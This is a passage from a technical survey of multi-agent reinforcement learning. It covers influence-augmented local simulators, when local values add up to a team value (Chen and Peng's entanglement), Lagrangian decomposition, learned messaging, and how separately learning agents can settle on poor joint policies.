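Part of the trouble is that the bound is loose. If we pair the real system with the model, as we did for weakly tied groups, they diverge with probability at most 0.005 at each step. This changes the value of any policy by at most 0.005 × (99 + 98 + … + 1), or about 25. The bound on the agent's loss is twice that, about 50, because the agent may underrate the best policy and overrate the one it picks. This is a weak guarantee, since 50 is half the largest possible return.

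Congeduti and colleagues also connect the loss to cross-entropy, the usual error measure for training neural networks to forecast probabilities. As the worst-case cross-entropy falls to its minimum, the bound falls to zero. But training reduces the average error rather than the worst-case error that the bound depends on, so a forecast can be very good on average and still be badly wrong about the one history that comes before a pile-up.

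Measuring the worst error from data is hardly practical either. A six-step rover problem has up to 64 histories at the last step. Their formula requires about 190,000 samples for each history to estimate its probabilities to within 0.01 with 95% confidence overall. They trained their rover forecast on 10,000 samples in total.

Their experiments therefore used average errors. They trained networks on three small problems, pausing at intervals to compute the best policy for the current approximate model and test it in the full system.

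- In the rover problem, with six steps, the policy was close to optimal after six passes through the training data, about when the forecast stopped improving. The average error tracked the loss well.
- In a network of four junctions, with four steps, reward again rose as the forecast improved. The correlation between error and loss was 0.64 for one of the two error measures.
- In a problem with two firefighters and three houses, also with four steps, reward rose as the error fell.

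These results suggest that average error is a useful guide, but the evidence is limited. The points in each comparison come from successive stages of training, when error and loss would both tend to fall anyway. A stricter test would compare several fully trained forecasts to see whether the one with the smallest error gives the best policy. Four to six steps are also too few to show whether small errors build up.

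It is also possible to check the quality of a solution without estimating the error. Oliehoek, Spaan and Witwicki (2015), in *Influence-Optimistic Local Values for Multiagent Planning*, assume that the rest of the system always acts in the way most helpful to the local agents. This gives an upper limit on what any joint policy can achieve, so a policy that comes close to the limit must be nearly optimal, however it was found. In some problems with more than 50 agents, the limit showed that a planner that did not try to forecast the real influences was essentially optimal, so an accurate forecast is not always necessary.

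### A simulator for every traffic light

Suau, He and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to deep reinforcement learning in *Influence-Augmented Local Simulators*, at first with a single learning agent. They combined a fast simulator of the agent's own surroundings with a model trained to predict the rest of the system's influence on them. They proved that if an agent acts only on its last k observations, then under a mild condition, basing the predictions on only the last k steps does not reduce the agent's performance.

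Their work on distributed simulators, from the same year, gives each agent its own local simulator and lets all agents learn at once:

1. All agents follow their current policies in a global simulator of the whole system. The program records each agent's local history and influence sources.
2. Each agent's forecast, a neural network, trains on its own records.
3. Each agent learns in its own local simulator for a set number of steps. These simulators run in parallel and don't communicate.
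4. The cycle starts again with the new policies.

Suau and colleagues tested this on two tasks with 4, 25, 49 and 100 agents. In the traffic task, an agent gets a higher reward when cars near its light move faster. The agent's forecast gives, for each of four roads, the probability that a car is about to enter.

In the warehouse task, each robot collects items from four shelves at the edges of its own 5 × 5 region and shares each shelf with a neighbour. It can't see its neighbours, so it uses a forecast to estimate where they are. If a simulated neighbour reaches an item first, the item disappears.

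The table shows the hours needed for four million training steps, including data collection. The forecasting models were retrained every million steps in the traffic task but trained only once in the warehouse task.

| Agents | Traffic, global simulator | Traffic, local simulators | Warehouse, global simulator | Warehouse, local simulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.2 | 1.6 | 14.8 | 2.2 |
| 25 | 47.0 | 2.3 | 97.0 | 2.7 |
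| 49 | 105.4 | 3.6 | 208.2 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 261.1 | 5.9 | 468.5 | 6.7 |

For 100 junctions, training took less than 6 hours instead of more than 10 days. But with 100 robots, the local simulators together used about 21 gigabytes of memory, compared with 0.6 for the global one. This load can be spread over many machines.

The computer cluster stopped every job after a week, so the largest runs in the global simulator ended early, after about 3.5 million steps in the traffic task and 2 million in the warehouse. The totals of 261 and 468 hours are therefore presumably extrapolations, and the rewards for 100 agents come from unequal amounts of training. In the smaller networks, where training was equally long, agents trained in the local simulators still learned more steadily and ended with better policies, especially in the warehouse.

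As a control, some agents learned in local simulators with untrained forecasts, and they did badly in both tasks. This shows that agents need reasonable forecasts of outside influences, and that practising alone in a fast simulator is not enough.

### When the other agents keep learning

The theorem behind the method requires fixed policies, but in these experiments every agent was changing its policy, so a forecast that was accurate at the start of a cycle could be wrong by the end.

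Suau and colleagues reply first that different joint policies often produce the same influences. In the extreme case of independent transitions, a single forecast stays valid however the policies change. They expect that most systems won't have fully independent transitions, but they think similar policies will usually produce similar influences.

Their second reply is that a wrong forecast may still lead to the right action. Suppose an agent's best action is worth 10 according to the old forecast and its second-best action 7. If correcting the forecast changes every value by at most 1.4, the first action is still worth at least 8.6 and the second at most 8.4. In general, the agent's best policy stays the same if the gap in value between its best and second-best actions is always more than twice the largest change.

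This argument is sound, but it rarely gives a guarantee for long tasks. With 100 steps and rewards up to 1, the formula allows values to change by up to 5,050 times the change in the forecast probabilities. A change of 0.01 in these probabilities could then shift values by about 50, far more than most gaps.

The third reply is that outdated forecasts can help. Agents that learn together in one simulator keep adjusting to each other's temporary mistakes. If a warehouse robot favours one shelf for a while, its neighbours learn to take items from its other shelves. When the robot changes its habits, its neighbours' policies get less reward. In separate simulators, each robot's surroundings behave the same way until the next forecast, so it learns from experience that is somewhat inaccurate but consistent.

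The experiments support this reply in only one of the tasks. In the warehouse, robots whose forecasts were trained only once, at the start, did as well as those whose forecasts were retrained every 500,000 or million steps, even though the old forecasts were very inaccurate by the end. Retraining every 100,000 steps led to worse policies. In the traffic task, agents whose forecasts were trained only at the start did worse, and the forecasts needed retraining at least every million steps.

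Suau and colleagues consider the warehouse robots more strongly coupled than the traffic lights, and leave adapting their method to strongly coupled systems for later work. But in their results, the warehouse task needed less retraining than the traffic task. The need for retraining may therefore depend less on the strength of coupling than on whether changes in the other agents' behaviour alter what the agent should do.

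A forecast can also go wrong because the agent's policy changes. Suppose that during data collection the agent's traffic light mostly follows a timer, and the light upstream follows a timer with the same rhythm. The network may learn that cars arrive whenever the agent's light is green. This stops being true once the agent starts choosing when to switch its light. In their single-agent work, Suau and colleagues recommend giving the network only a d-separating set of variables. They prove that the true relation between such a set and the sources stays the same when the agent changes its policy, as long as the policy depends only on the agent's local history.

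### Where the data and the list of sources come from

Training with local simulators still requires the global simulator, because every round of training for the forecasts needs new data from it. Suau and colleagues say each update needs little data, at most 80,000 samples, compared with four million steps for training the agents. The total depends on how often the forecasts are retrained. With 100 warehouse robots, collecting data and training the forecasts took 1.1 of 6.7 hours when done once, but 45 of 51 hours when done every 100,000 steps. This time also grows with the network, so a system whose influences change quickly would lose much of the advantage. Suau and colleagues suggest looking for ways to calculate how a change in policies affects the influences without new simulations.

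Real-world data may be an alternative when no good global simulator exists. *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States* (2026) proposes ASTRA, a method that uses such data to correct a simplified simulator. A recurrent network, which keeps a memory of past states and actions, learns to bring the simulator's predictions closer to reality. Extra terms in the training objective encourage the network to retain information relevant to the task. ASTRA corrects the predicted state directly and doesn't forecast influence sources.

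Suau and colleagues' method requires someone to name the sources and build an accurate local simulator. They reply that some knowledge of the field is usually enough, and that good simulators already exist for traffic, robots and other systems. This is convincing for their two tasks, because a road map shows where cars enter and a floor plan shows which robots share a shelf. It is less convincing for systems whose connections nobody has mapped. If a designer overlooks a car park that empties into the junction, the local simulator will leave out those cars however much the forecast is trained.

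More recent work tries to learn this structure from data. In *Latent Perspective-Taking via a Schrödinger Bridge in Influence-Augmented Local Models*, Alcedo, Lima and Alami (2026) study a robot that follows another agent to an unknown destination without colliding with it or losing sight of it. Their program learns the local variables and dynamics from the robot's observations, and also which parts of the history to use. The main outside influence is what the other agent believes about its surroundings. The robot estimates this by starting from its own beliefs and simulating how they would change if it were in the other agent's position.

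In a small grid world, robots using this method learned faster and earned more reward than robots that received the other agent's true current beliefs but no history. These preliminary results come from five training runs in which the other agent followed a fixed policy. The method also assumes that both agents perceive and act in the same way.

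## When the value of the whole is a sum of local values

Many practitioners do without any forecast of outside influences. Each agent learns a value from its own observations alone, and they add these up:

V(s₁, …, s_N) ≈ V₁(s₁) + … + V_N(s_N)

The ride-hailing companies DiDi and Lyft estimate the value of a whole fleet as a sum of local values when they assign orders to drivers (Chen and Peng, 2025, *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement*).

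The sum seems to ignore competition, since an order that one driver takes is lost to the others. Which drivers compete depends on where they and the passengers are, so a fixed interaction graph that covered every possible conflict would link nearly every pair of drivers in the city. By the first premise, this is a bad case for division, but the method has worked well in practice. Chen and Peng asked when such a sum gives the right value for a given policy.

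### Two dispatch rules

Suppose drivers A and B share a taxi rank. Each is either free or carrying a passenger, and earns 1 for every step spent carrying. A trip ends after each step with probability ½. One new order arrives at every step, and γ = 0.5.

Under the first rule, the dispatcher tosses a coin to pick a driver and loses the order if that driver is busy. Under the second, the order goes to a free driver, and the dispatcher tosses a coin only if both are free. The table compares the true value with the sum of the values that the drivers would learn separately.

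| Drivers carrying a passenger | Coin toss, true value | Coin toss, sum | Free driver first, true value | Free driver first, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1.19 | 1.47 |
| One | 2 | 2 | 2.38 | 2.32 |
| Both | 3 | 3 | 3.14 | 3.16 |

With the coin toss, a free driver is worth 0.5 and a busy one 1.5, and the sum of the drivers' values always equals the value of the whole. The drivers are still coupled, since they can never both pick up a new passenger in the same step.

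No choice of local values is exact under the second rule. If the values were a sum, those of "none" and "both" would add up to twice the value of "one", which is 4.8, but they add up to 4.3. The second rule earns more in every state because it takes both drivers into account, but this also prevents its value from being a sum of local values.

### When the sum is exact

The coin toss is a random choice between two cases. Either A gets the offer and B doesn't, or the reverse, and within each case the drivers move independently. Chen and Peng call two agents separable if their joint transition matrix has the form

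P = x₁(A₁ ⊗ B₁) + x₂(A₂ ⊗ B₂) + …

Each Aⱼ and Bⱼ is a transition matrix for one agent, ⊗ means that the two agents move independently, and the weights xⱼ add up to 1. For the coin toss, both weights are ½. If no such form exists, the agents are entangled. Chen and Peng borrowed the term from quantum physics, where the definition is almost the same but the weights can't be negative. They use state-action pairs instead of states, so that rewards can depend on actions.

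Agents are separable if and only if the probabilities for each agent's next state depend only on that agent's own current state. Their moves may be correlated in any way that satisfies this condition. In one of Chen and Peng's examples, two agents each have states 0 and 1. They move to the same state unless both are currently in state 1, in which case they move to different states. Each agent always has an even chance of moving to 0 or 1, so the two are separable, although the formula needs a negative weight.

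Their main theorem is that local values add up exactly under every choice of local rewards if and only if the agents are separable. The "if" direction follows from averaging. A's expected reward at the next step depends only on A's current state, not on B's, and repeating the argument one step at a time extends this to every future step.

For the other direction, suppose that B's state does affect A's future. Suppose also that B gets no reward and A is rewarded for an outcome that B makes more likely. The total value then depends on B's state, and reversing the sign of A's reward reverses this dependence. But B's local value is the same in both cases, because B's own rewards are zero, so the sum of local values must be wrong in at least one of them.

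This argument assumes that each agent learns from its own rewards. If B's state shifts A's chances by the same amount whatever A is doing, the total value can still be a sum of local terms, but B's term has to include some of A's rewards. Methods that fit all the terms jointly to a shared reward can find such a sum.

### Measuring entanglement

Most real systems are entangled to some degree. Chen and Peng measure how much by asking how well an agent's own state and action predict its next ones. For agent A, the entanglement E_A is the total variation distance between the true probabilities and the best such prediction, in the joint state where the distance is largest. If r_A and r_B are the agents' largest possible rewards, then

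error of the sum ≤ 4γ(E_A r_A + E_B r_B)/(1 − γ)²

Under the second dispatch rule, a free driver gets the order with probability ½ if the other driver is also free and 1 if the other is busy. The best single guess is ¾, which is off by ¼ in both cases, so each driver's entanglement is ¼. The resulting error bound is 4, which is uninformative because the value of the whole system can't exceed 4. The actual error is at most 0.28.

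A second version weights each joint state by how often it occurs. Both drivers are free in only 1 step out of 11, so a guess of 1 is nearly always right, and the entanglement falls to 1/22. The average error is 0.07, or about 3% of the average value, and the bound on it is 0.73.

The bound is much weaker for agents that look far ahead. As a share of the largest possible value, it is four times the average entanglement when γ = 0.5 and 396 times when γ = 0.99. To bring the bound down to 1% when γ = 0.99, the average entanglement would have to be below 0.000025.

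Value estimates with a small average error are good enough to judge a fixed policy, but they can mislead an agent that uses them to improve the policy. Koller and Parr (2013) give an example in *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs*, with one agent and four states in a row, where the middle two give a reward of 1. An agent that always tries to move right spends 89% of its time in the last state and 0.1% in the first. A curve fitted mainly to the frequent states gave the first state a higher value than the second, so the new policy was to always move left. The same error then occurred in reverse, and the agent switched between the two bad policies forever. When the fit gave all states equal weight, the agent found the best policy.

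### Why a large pool is easier than a pair

Suppose 1,000 drivers share one rank and the dispatcher gives free drivers 500 orders per step, the same number per driver as before. In the long run about 333 drivers are free at any moment, and this number typically varies by about 15, so there are practically always enough orders for all of them. A free driver is worth 0.8 and a busy one 1.6, almost regardless of what the others are doing. In any situation that normally occurs, the total value is therefore almost exactly the sum of the drivers' individual values, even though any driver can in principle take an order from any other.

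If the same drivers are divided into 500 pairs, each with its own rank and one order per step, every driver has a single competitor, so the interaction graph is as sparse as it can be without being empty. A free driver is worth 0.59 if the partner is also free and 0.79 if the partner is busy. The locally learned value is 0.74 in both cases, and its errors stay the same however many pairs there are.

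Chen and Peng prove a general result of this kind for restless bandits, a standard model of many agents that share a budget. All N agents are identical, and at every step exactly M of them can be active while the rest are idle, as when a health service can contact only some of its patients each day. Restless bandits are a type of weakly coupled decision process, in which agents transition independently but shared limits restrict which actions they can take together.

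An index policy gives every local state a priority and activates agents in order of priority until the budget runs out. Whether one agent becomes active depends on how many others have higher priority. In a large population, the share of agents in each state stays close to a fixed number, so an agent's own state almost determines its chance of becoming active. If agents behave roughly independently and half are in some state on average, that share typically varies by 5 percentage points with 100 agents and by 0.5 with 10,000.

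The theorem bounds each agent's time-weighted entanglement by C/√N, where C doesn't depend on N. Adding up N such errors gives a total error of order √N. The value of the whole system normally grows in proportion to N, so the relative error is of order 1/√N, and 100 times as many agents reduce it by a factor of ten. The proof requires that the shares settle at the same fixed point from any start, and that at that point there is a state in which only some of the agents are active.

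The relative error makes the sum look better than it is. Under the same conditions, the total value varies by only about √N around its average, so a single constant for every state would also have a relative error of order 1/√N. A dispatcher who compares two assignments needs the differences between states, which a constant doesn't give. The fall in each agent's entanglement is stronger evidence for local learning, because it means an agent's expected earnings depend on little besides its own state.

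### Estimating entanglement from data

A company can test a dispatch policy in the real world, but Lyft's experiment needed a complex design and a lot of engineering, and a good result wouldn't show that the values were accurate. Chen and Peng propose estimating entanglement from a simulation instead. For a weakly coupled process the steps are:

1. Run the policy and record the joint state at each step.
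2. For one agent, note the probability of each action that the policy gives it in that joint state.
3. Find the probabilities, based only on the agent's own state, that come closest to these on average.
4. Half the remaining average difference, added up over the actions, is an estimate of an upper limit on the agent's entanglement.

This requires knowing the policy but not the transition probabilities. The test is conservative, since low entanglement ensures a small error but high entanglement doesn't imply a large one. For example, if all rewards are zero, the sum is exact for any policy.

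The experiment used a standard restless bandit with up to 1,800 agents, enough for more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ joint states. Each agent has four states in a circle, with rewards of −1, 0, 0 and 1. At each step, a fifth of the agents are active. An active agent moves forward with probability ½, and an idle one moves back with probability ½. The estimated entanglement fell in proportion to 1/√N, and the relative error of the summed values never exceeded 3%. With 900 agents, the entanglement estimate settled in fewer than 900 steps, and the error of the summed values settled in about 2,700.

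These experiments used γ = 0.5, so a reward five steps ahead counts for about 3% of its full value. The agents were also identical, whereas real drivers differ and their assignments depend on which orders have just come in. Chen and Peng extend the theory to shared outside information, such as new orders, that the agents can't influence, but they didn't test it on ride-hailing data.

### Sparse systems whose values don't add up

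*Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2011) uses the example of a ring of computers in which each can bring down the next. The table gives the probability that a computer works at the next step if nobody reboots it.

| | Previous computer works | Previous computer has failed |
|---|---|---|
| This computer works | 0.95 | 0.475 |
| This computer has failed | 0.0475 | 0.0238 |

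A working neighbour raises the chance that a computer will be working at the next step by 0.475 if the computer works now, but by only 0.024 if it has failed. A sum with one term per computer cannot produce both increases, even though only one neighbour directly affects each computer. Because Chen and Peng's worst-case measure depends only on an agent's neighbours, it is the same for a ring of 10 computers as for a ring of 10,000.

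Over longer periods, the value comes to depend on everything that influences a reward, even indirectly. Koller and Parr think that it may still often be close to a sum of terms with a few variables each, such as one term for each pair of neighbouring computers. Guestrin and colleagues used sums of this kind in problems with more than 10⁴⁰ states. If their method settles on a policy, then

loss in value ≤ 2γβ/(1 − γ)

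where β is the largest amount by which the fitted value of a state differs from its reward plus the discounted fitted value of what follows. The program can compute β, so the designer can check the fit afterwards and add larger terms if it is poor.

Backup systems are another case. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) analyzes a game in which two agents each decide whether to repair a component. Suppose both components are broken, the system earns 10 if at least one works, and each repair costs 2. One repair is then worth 8, two are worth 6, and none is worth 0. A repair by the first agent adds 8 if the second does nothing but subtracts 2 if the second also repairs, so the total can't be written as a sum of one value for each agent's action.

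### Prices for shared resources

Lagrangian decomposition is an older way to get a sum of local values for weakly coupled processes. It replaces the limit on a shared resource with a penalty for each unit used. Each agent solves its own problem with this penalty subtracted from its reward, and the planner adds up the agents' values plus the per-unit penalty times the amount of resource available. The total is never below the best achievable value, because the limit now has to hold only on average.

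Relaxing a resource limit so that it holds only on average can overstate the true value by an arbitrarily large amount, as Adelman and Mersereau (2008) showed in *Relaxations of Weakly Coupled Stochastic Dynamic Programs*. In the simplest case, an agent needs two units of a resource to earn anything, but only one is available, so the true value is zero. Under the relaxed limit, the agent can use two units half the time and earn half the reward on average. The error is therefore half the reward, which can be any size.

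In the paper's electronic companion, Adelman and Mersereau give an example with two agents, one unit of resource and a single step. In the most common state, one agent needs the full unit to earn 1 and the other needs 0.6 of it to earn the same, so only one of them can earn. At the best price of 1, the first agent makes no profit, the second makes 0.4, and the unit is worth 1, for a total of 1.4. Over all four states, Lagrangian decomposition gives 1.24, while the true value is 0.9. Adelman and Mersereau's alternative, which uses linear programming to fit the sum directly and enforces the resource limit in every state, gives 1.

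The two methods give the same bound for restless bandits in which at most one agent can be active and the resource has a positive price. Brown and Zhang (2023) examined when the methods agree in weakly coupled problems more generally. Even when they agree, the bound can be too high.

Lagrangian decomposition also works well with many similar agents. For restless bandits, earlier work had shown that its error per agent approaches zero as the number of agents grows. The method estimates the value of the best policy and needs the transition probabilities. Chen and Peng's local values instead describe a policy already in use and require only data from it.

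### Learning which messages are needed

If local values fail to add up to the team's value because agents lack information about each other, a few messages may be enough to correct the mismatch. *Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions Via Communication Minimization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) lets each agent's value depend on its own history and on messages from others, and uses a neural network to combine these values into a team value. Besides the usual term for learning values, the training objective rewards messages that make the receiver's best action easier to predict and penalizes messages that carry more information than necessary.

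Their simplest test has three sensors in a row. A target is always present between sensors 1 and 2 and is worth 20 if both scan it. A second target appears half the time between sensors 2 and 3 and is worth 30. Each scan costs 5. When the second target appears, sensors 2 and 3 should scan it and sensor 1 should stay off, which earns 20. Otherwise, sensors 1 and 2 should scan the first target, which earns 10. The best average is therefore 15.

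Sensor 1 can't see the second target. With QMIX, a standard method without messages, the team earned only 12.5, which is what it gets if sensor 1 always scans and wastes 5 half the time. With messages, sensor 3 learned to send sensor 1 a single bit indicating whether the second target is there, and the other sensors sent nothing. When the penalty was too large, no sensor sent anything, and when it was too small, sensor 2 sent the same information as sensor 3.

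Wang and colleagues also tested their method on six battles from the video game StarCraft II, with the units' sight range reduced from 9 to 2. Teams trained with their method did about as well without the 80% of messages that mattered least, while an attention-based method lost much of its performance when the same share was deleted. Without any messages, the win rates of Wang and colleagues' teams also fell sharply, so the values were nearly decomposable but not fully.

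"Nearly decomposable" here means that agents rarely need information from each other, whereas Simon meant that the ties between groups are weak. For example, sensor 3 sends only one bit, but that bit completely changes what sensor 1 should do.

Two of the authors later worked on the coordination graphs that drop links where a pair of actions matters little. *Bridging MARL to SARL* (2026) replaces messages between pairs of agents with one shared signal. It calls a team value consensus-separable if that value is a sum of local values once every agent knows the signal, and it compares the signal to the price in Lagrangian methods. For the two drivers at the rank, the number of free drivers would be a sufficient signal. But the signal depends only on what the agents observe, not on what they do, so even a signal that describes the whole state doesn't make every value a sum. In the repair game,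 even when both agents know that both components are broken, the team value still isn't a sum of separate values for their two repairs.

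## Why good local learning can still give a poor joint policy

The fourth premise is that agents that learn separately reach a joint policy close to the best one. Accurate local values don't guarantee this. Chen and Peng's entanglement measure, for instance, indicates whether local values sum to the joint value under a given policy, but not whether that policy is good. In their work on average reward, Zhang and colleagues describe two ways the premise can fail even if every agent knows its values exactly.

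### Two agents with the same goal

Two agents each choose a or b at every step and share the reward. The situation never changes, so there is nothing to observe.

| | Agent 2 chooses a | Agent 2 chooses b |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses a | 2 | 0 |
| Agent 1 chooses b | 0 | 1 |

If agent 1 chooses a with probability p and agent 2 does so with probability q, the average reward is

J = 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p − q + 3pq

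If agent 2 chooses a with probability q, agent 1 earns 2q on average from a and 1 − q from b, so a is better only if q is above one third. The same holds for agent 2. If both agents start out choosing a less than one third of the time, each correctly finds that b is better and chooses a even less often, which makes b better still for the other.

In gradient learning, each agent changes its probability of choosing a in proportion to the slope of the reward, which is 3q − 1 for agent 1. With p = q = 0.2 and a step size of 0.1, both probabilities fall to 0.16, 0.11, 0.04 and then 0, while the average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.76, 0.82, 0.92 and 1. Because the reward rises at every step, neither agent has any sign that learning is going wrong, even though they would earn 2 if both chose a.

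With very small steps, the agents end at (b, b) whenever p + q starts below 2/3, which is true of 2/9 of all possible starting points. Agents that start by choosing between their two actions with equal probability would reach the better outcome in this game.

A central learner avoids this problem because it assigns a probability to each pair of actions, and moving probability from (b, b) to (a, a) always raises the reward. Separate agents can't make that move, because a change by one of them mostly produces mismatches. The two traffic lights on the avenue had the same limitation. The game also shows that learning leads separate agents to (b, b) from a whole region of starting points.

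Zhang and colleagues also built a version in which each agent's reward depends only on its own state and action, as in most of the networks discussed so far. Each agent has three states. At A, action b earns 1 and the agent usually stays, while action a earns nothing and usually moves the agent to B. An agent at B earns nothing. If both agents are at B, each moves with probability 0.9 to C, where the reward is 10. An agent alone at B usually stays there. The team averages 6.18 per step if both agents always choose a and 1.87 if both always choose b. When both rarely choose a, an agent that tries it gives up a safe reward to wait at B for a partner that seldom arrives, so gradient learning again leads to the worse outcome.

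This trap causes a large loss because the agents are strongly coupled. A partner at B raises the chance of reaching C from 0 to 0.9. If the other agent could shift the distribution of an agent's next state by at most ε, the bound for weakly tied groups would limit the error in value from ignoring the other agent. Call this limit D. If neither agent can raise the team's total by changing its policy alone, each agent's value falls short of its value under the best joint policy by at most 4D. For ε = 0.001, 4D is 3.6% of the largest possible value with γ = 0.9 and about 40% with γ = 0.99. Weak ties therefore limit the loss from a trap, at least for agents that don't look far ahead, but having few links doesn't, since the original game has only one link and its loss is still large.

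### When agents can't see enough

In Zhang and colleagues' second example, agent 2 makes no choices. It receives a reward of 1 per step in state L or R and nothing in M. Agent 1's action moves agent 2 between states, but agent 1 can't see which state agent 2 is in.

| Agent 2's state | After "left" | After "right" |
|---|---|---|
| L | L | M |
| M | L | R |
| R | M | R |

If agent 1 always chooses "left", agent 2 stays in L and the team earns 1 per step. If agent 1 tosses a coin, agent 2 spends a third of its time in each state and the team earns 2/3 per step. With the coin toss, the slope is zero because choosing "left" more often helps when agent 2 is in L and hurts equally when it is in R, and agent 1 can't tell the two apart. A learner that follows the slope therefore stops there, although agent 1 could raise the reward to 10/13 (about 0.77) by choosing "left" a quarter of the time.

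The example proves that a zero slope doesn't rule out an improvement by one agent alone. It is weaker evidence that learners get stuck. The average reward is 1 − x/(1 − x), where x = p(1 − p) and p is the probability of "left". This is lowest at p = ½, so the coin toss is the worst policy available, and the slightest noise in the data would push the learner toward a better one.

*Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) gives an example in which limited observation can lead an agent to learn a poor policy. A single agent is on the left or the right but doesn't know which. Staying on the right has no penalty, staying on the left has a penalty of 1, and every move across has a penalty of 2. With a discount factor of 0.8 and a 60% chance of starting on the left, the expected discounted penalty is 1.2 for always choosing "right" and 5.4 for always choosing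 "left". Yet an agent that starts with a probability of "right" below about 0.32 learns to always choose "left".

This happens because a gradient measures the effect of departing from the current policy once. When the policy changes only slightly, two departures in a row are so rare that they don't affect the gradient. From the left side, going right once and then returning costs 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8, compared with 5 for staying put. The same problem arises in the two-agent game, except that the two departures must come from different agents at the same moment.

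DeWeese and Qu propose that the agent draw a fixed rule at random and keep it for k steps before drawing again. Going right and staying there for four steps in all before returning has a cost of about 4.5, so the agent can discover that going right is worthwhile. They prove that the loss compared with the best fixed rule shrinks exponentially as k grows. But for several agents, their theory requires a probability for every combination of the agents' rules, so the agents no longer learn separately during training. Ten agents with ten states and two actions each have 2¹⁰⁰ such combinations.

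### What the convergence theorem covers

Because of these examples, Zhang and colleagues prove only that ordinary actor-critic learning reaches a point where the slope is small. Their bound has the form

squared slope ≤ constant × (training error + feature error² + ρ^(2(κ+1)))

The first term comes from finite data and from critics that lag behind the changing policies. The second comes from using features instead of a table. The third is the truncation error, in which ρ is the rate in the exponential decay property. With step sizes that shrink over time, the bound on the training error falls more slowly than T^(−1/4), where T is the number of steps. Reducing the bound tenfold therefore takes more than 10,000 times as many steps.

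Their simulation shows how the second and third terms can conflict. Up to 64 maintenance units, each healthy or faulty, decide whether to intervene, and their neighbours' health and actions affect them. With 16 features per unit, units in a row earned 0.68 each with κ = 1 but only 0.39 with κ = 3. With 32 features the difference disappeared. On a square grid, units with κ = 2 or 3 needed 64 features to match those with κ = 1. Units with full tables did worse, earning at most 0.37 in a row and 0.06 on a grid, though they had little chance to fill the tables in 3,000 training steps.

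None of the three terms measures the distance to the best joint policy. At (b, b), all three could be zero and the agents would still get only half the reward they could.

### Adding randomness to remove the traps

To obtain a stronger guarantee, Zhang and colleagues add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random a policy is, to the objective. With two actions, entropy is zero if the policy always picks the same one and about 0.69 if it picks each with equal probability. Each agent's bonus is its policy's entropy averaged over its local states with fixed weights, then multiplied by a number ι.

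If ι is large enough, separate learners reach the highest value of this new objective, apart from the same three kinds of error. The theorem requires every local state to have a positive weight and every action to keep at least some minimum probability throughout learning. It also requires ι to exceed a bound on the curvature of the reward, divided by the smallest weight. The weights add up to one, so with ten local states the smallest is at most 0.1, and ι must be more than ten times the curvature bound.

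The two-agent game shows both the benefit and the drawback. The table lists the points where learning can settle for different values of ι, and the average reward at each point without the bonus.

| ι | Probability of a | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.06 or 0.999 | 0.89 or 1.99 |
| 0.35 | 0.997 | 1.99 |
| 0.75 | 0.91 | 1.66 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

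Setting ι to 0.35 removes the trap with almost no loss of reward. But the proof relies on making the objective curve downward in every direction, which requires ι to be at least 0.75 here. At ι = 2, the agents earn less reward than they would in the trap.

In the example with the hidden state, the new objective is concave once ι is above 8/9, and its only peak is at the coin toss. The learner then reliably finds the global optimum of the new objective, but this is the policy with the lowest reward. Zhang and colleagues call entropy a remedy rather than a universal fix, because the guarantee requires so much of it.

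### When local policies are provably near-optimal

*Global Convergence of Localized Policy Iteration in Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper with the same first author, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that agents using only local information can come close to the best central policy. Each agent sees the states of all agents within κ hops, not just its own. In every round, the agents estimate truncated values and then repeatedly adjust their policies in response to those of nearby agents.

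The paper first bounds how much value is lost if agents see only κ hops:

loss ≤ constant / (κ + 1)^μ

This is polynomial decay. With μ = 1, doubling κ + 1 halves the bound, whereas exponential decay with ρ = 0.5 halves it with every hop. The bound falls to 1% of the constant or less once κ + 1 reaches 100 under the polynomial decay and 7 under the exponential decay.

The result holds under three conditions. The discount factor must be below 0.8, a limit the paper attributes to its method of proof. The couplings to each agent, including its control over its own state, must add up to less than ½. The objective must again include an entropy bonus, with weight τ above a threshold. The exponent μ grows as coupling weakens and τ increases. If the couplings add up to ¼, μ is at most 1.

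The required bonus is far larger than the rewards. With two actions, rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.5, getting μ = 1 takes τ = 217. With ten agents, the best policy then gives each action a probability within 0.0002 of ½. Agents that ignore all states and choose each action with equal probability come within 0.005 of the highest possible value of this objective, but the theorem guarantees that accuracy only for neighbourhoods of more than 660 hops. Near-optimality is therefore easy to achieve here and implies little about reward. The theorem for the learning method needs a bonus almost seven times as large.

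The two papers don't contradict each other, because the traps occur without an entropy bonus and both global guarantees rely on a strong one. With a bonus weight of 217, the agents in the two-agent game would avoid the trap by choosing actions almost uniformly at random and earn about 0.75.

The 2022 experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. Agents in a row decided when to pay for protection against something spreading along the row, such as a disease. Zhang and colleagues set γ = 0.95 and τ between 0.02 and 0.1, well outside the theorem's conditions. In rows of 5, 10 and 15, agents got better results but learned more slowly when they could see farther. The experiments compared neighbourhood sizes only with one another, so they don't show how close the agents came to the best central policy.

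A proof that a good local policy exists may not show that learners will find it. *Local Policies for Graph-Structured Markov Decision Processes*, by Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright, studies when local policies can come close to the best global one. According to Zhang and colleagues, the paper's multi-agent result covers policies that use neighbours' states and choose actions jointly, and how to compute such a policy efficiently is still an open question.

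### Separate choices from a shared value

Agents that have learned the team's value correctly may still choose badly if each acts on its own part of that value. Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026) argue in *Action-Graph Policies* that this can happen when the value splits exactly into terms. In their example, two agents each choose action 0 or 1.

| Joint action | Agent 1's term | Agent 2's term | Pair term | Total |
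|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Each agent's own term is highest for action 1, so the agents choose it and together get 2 instead of 3. This happens only because they ignore the pair term. If the value were only a sum of individual terms, as in Chen and Peng's work, separate greedy choices would always find the best joint action.

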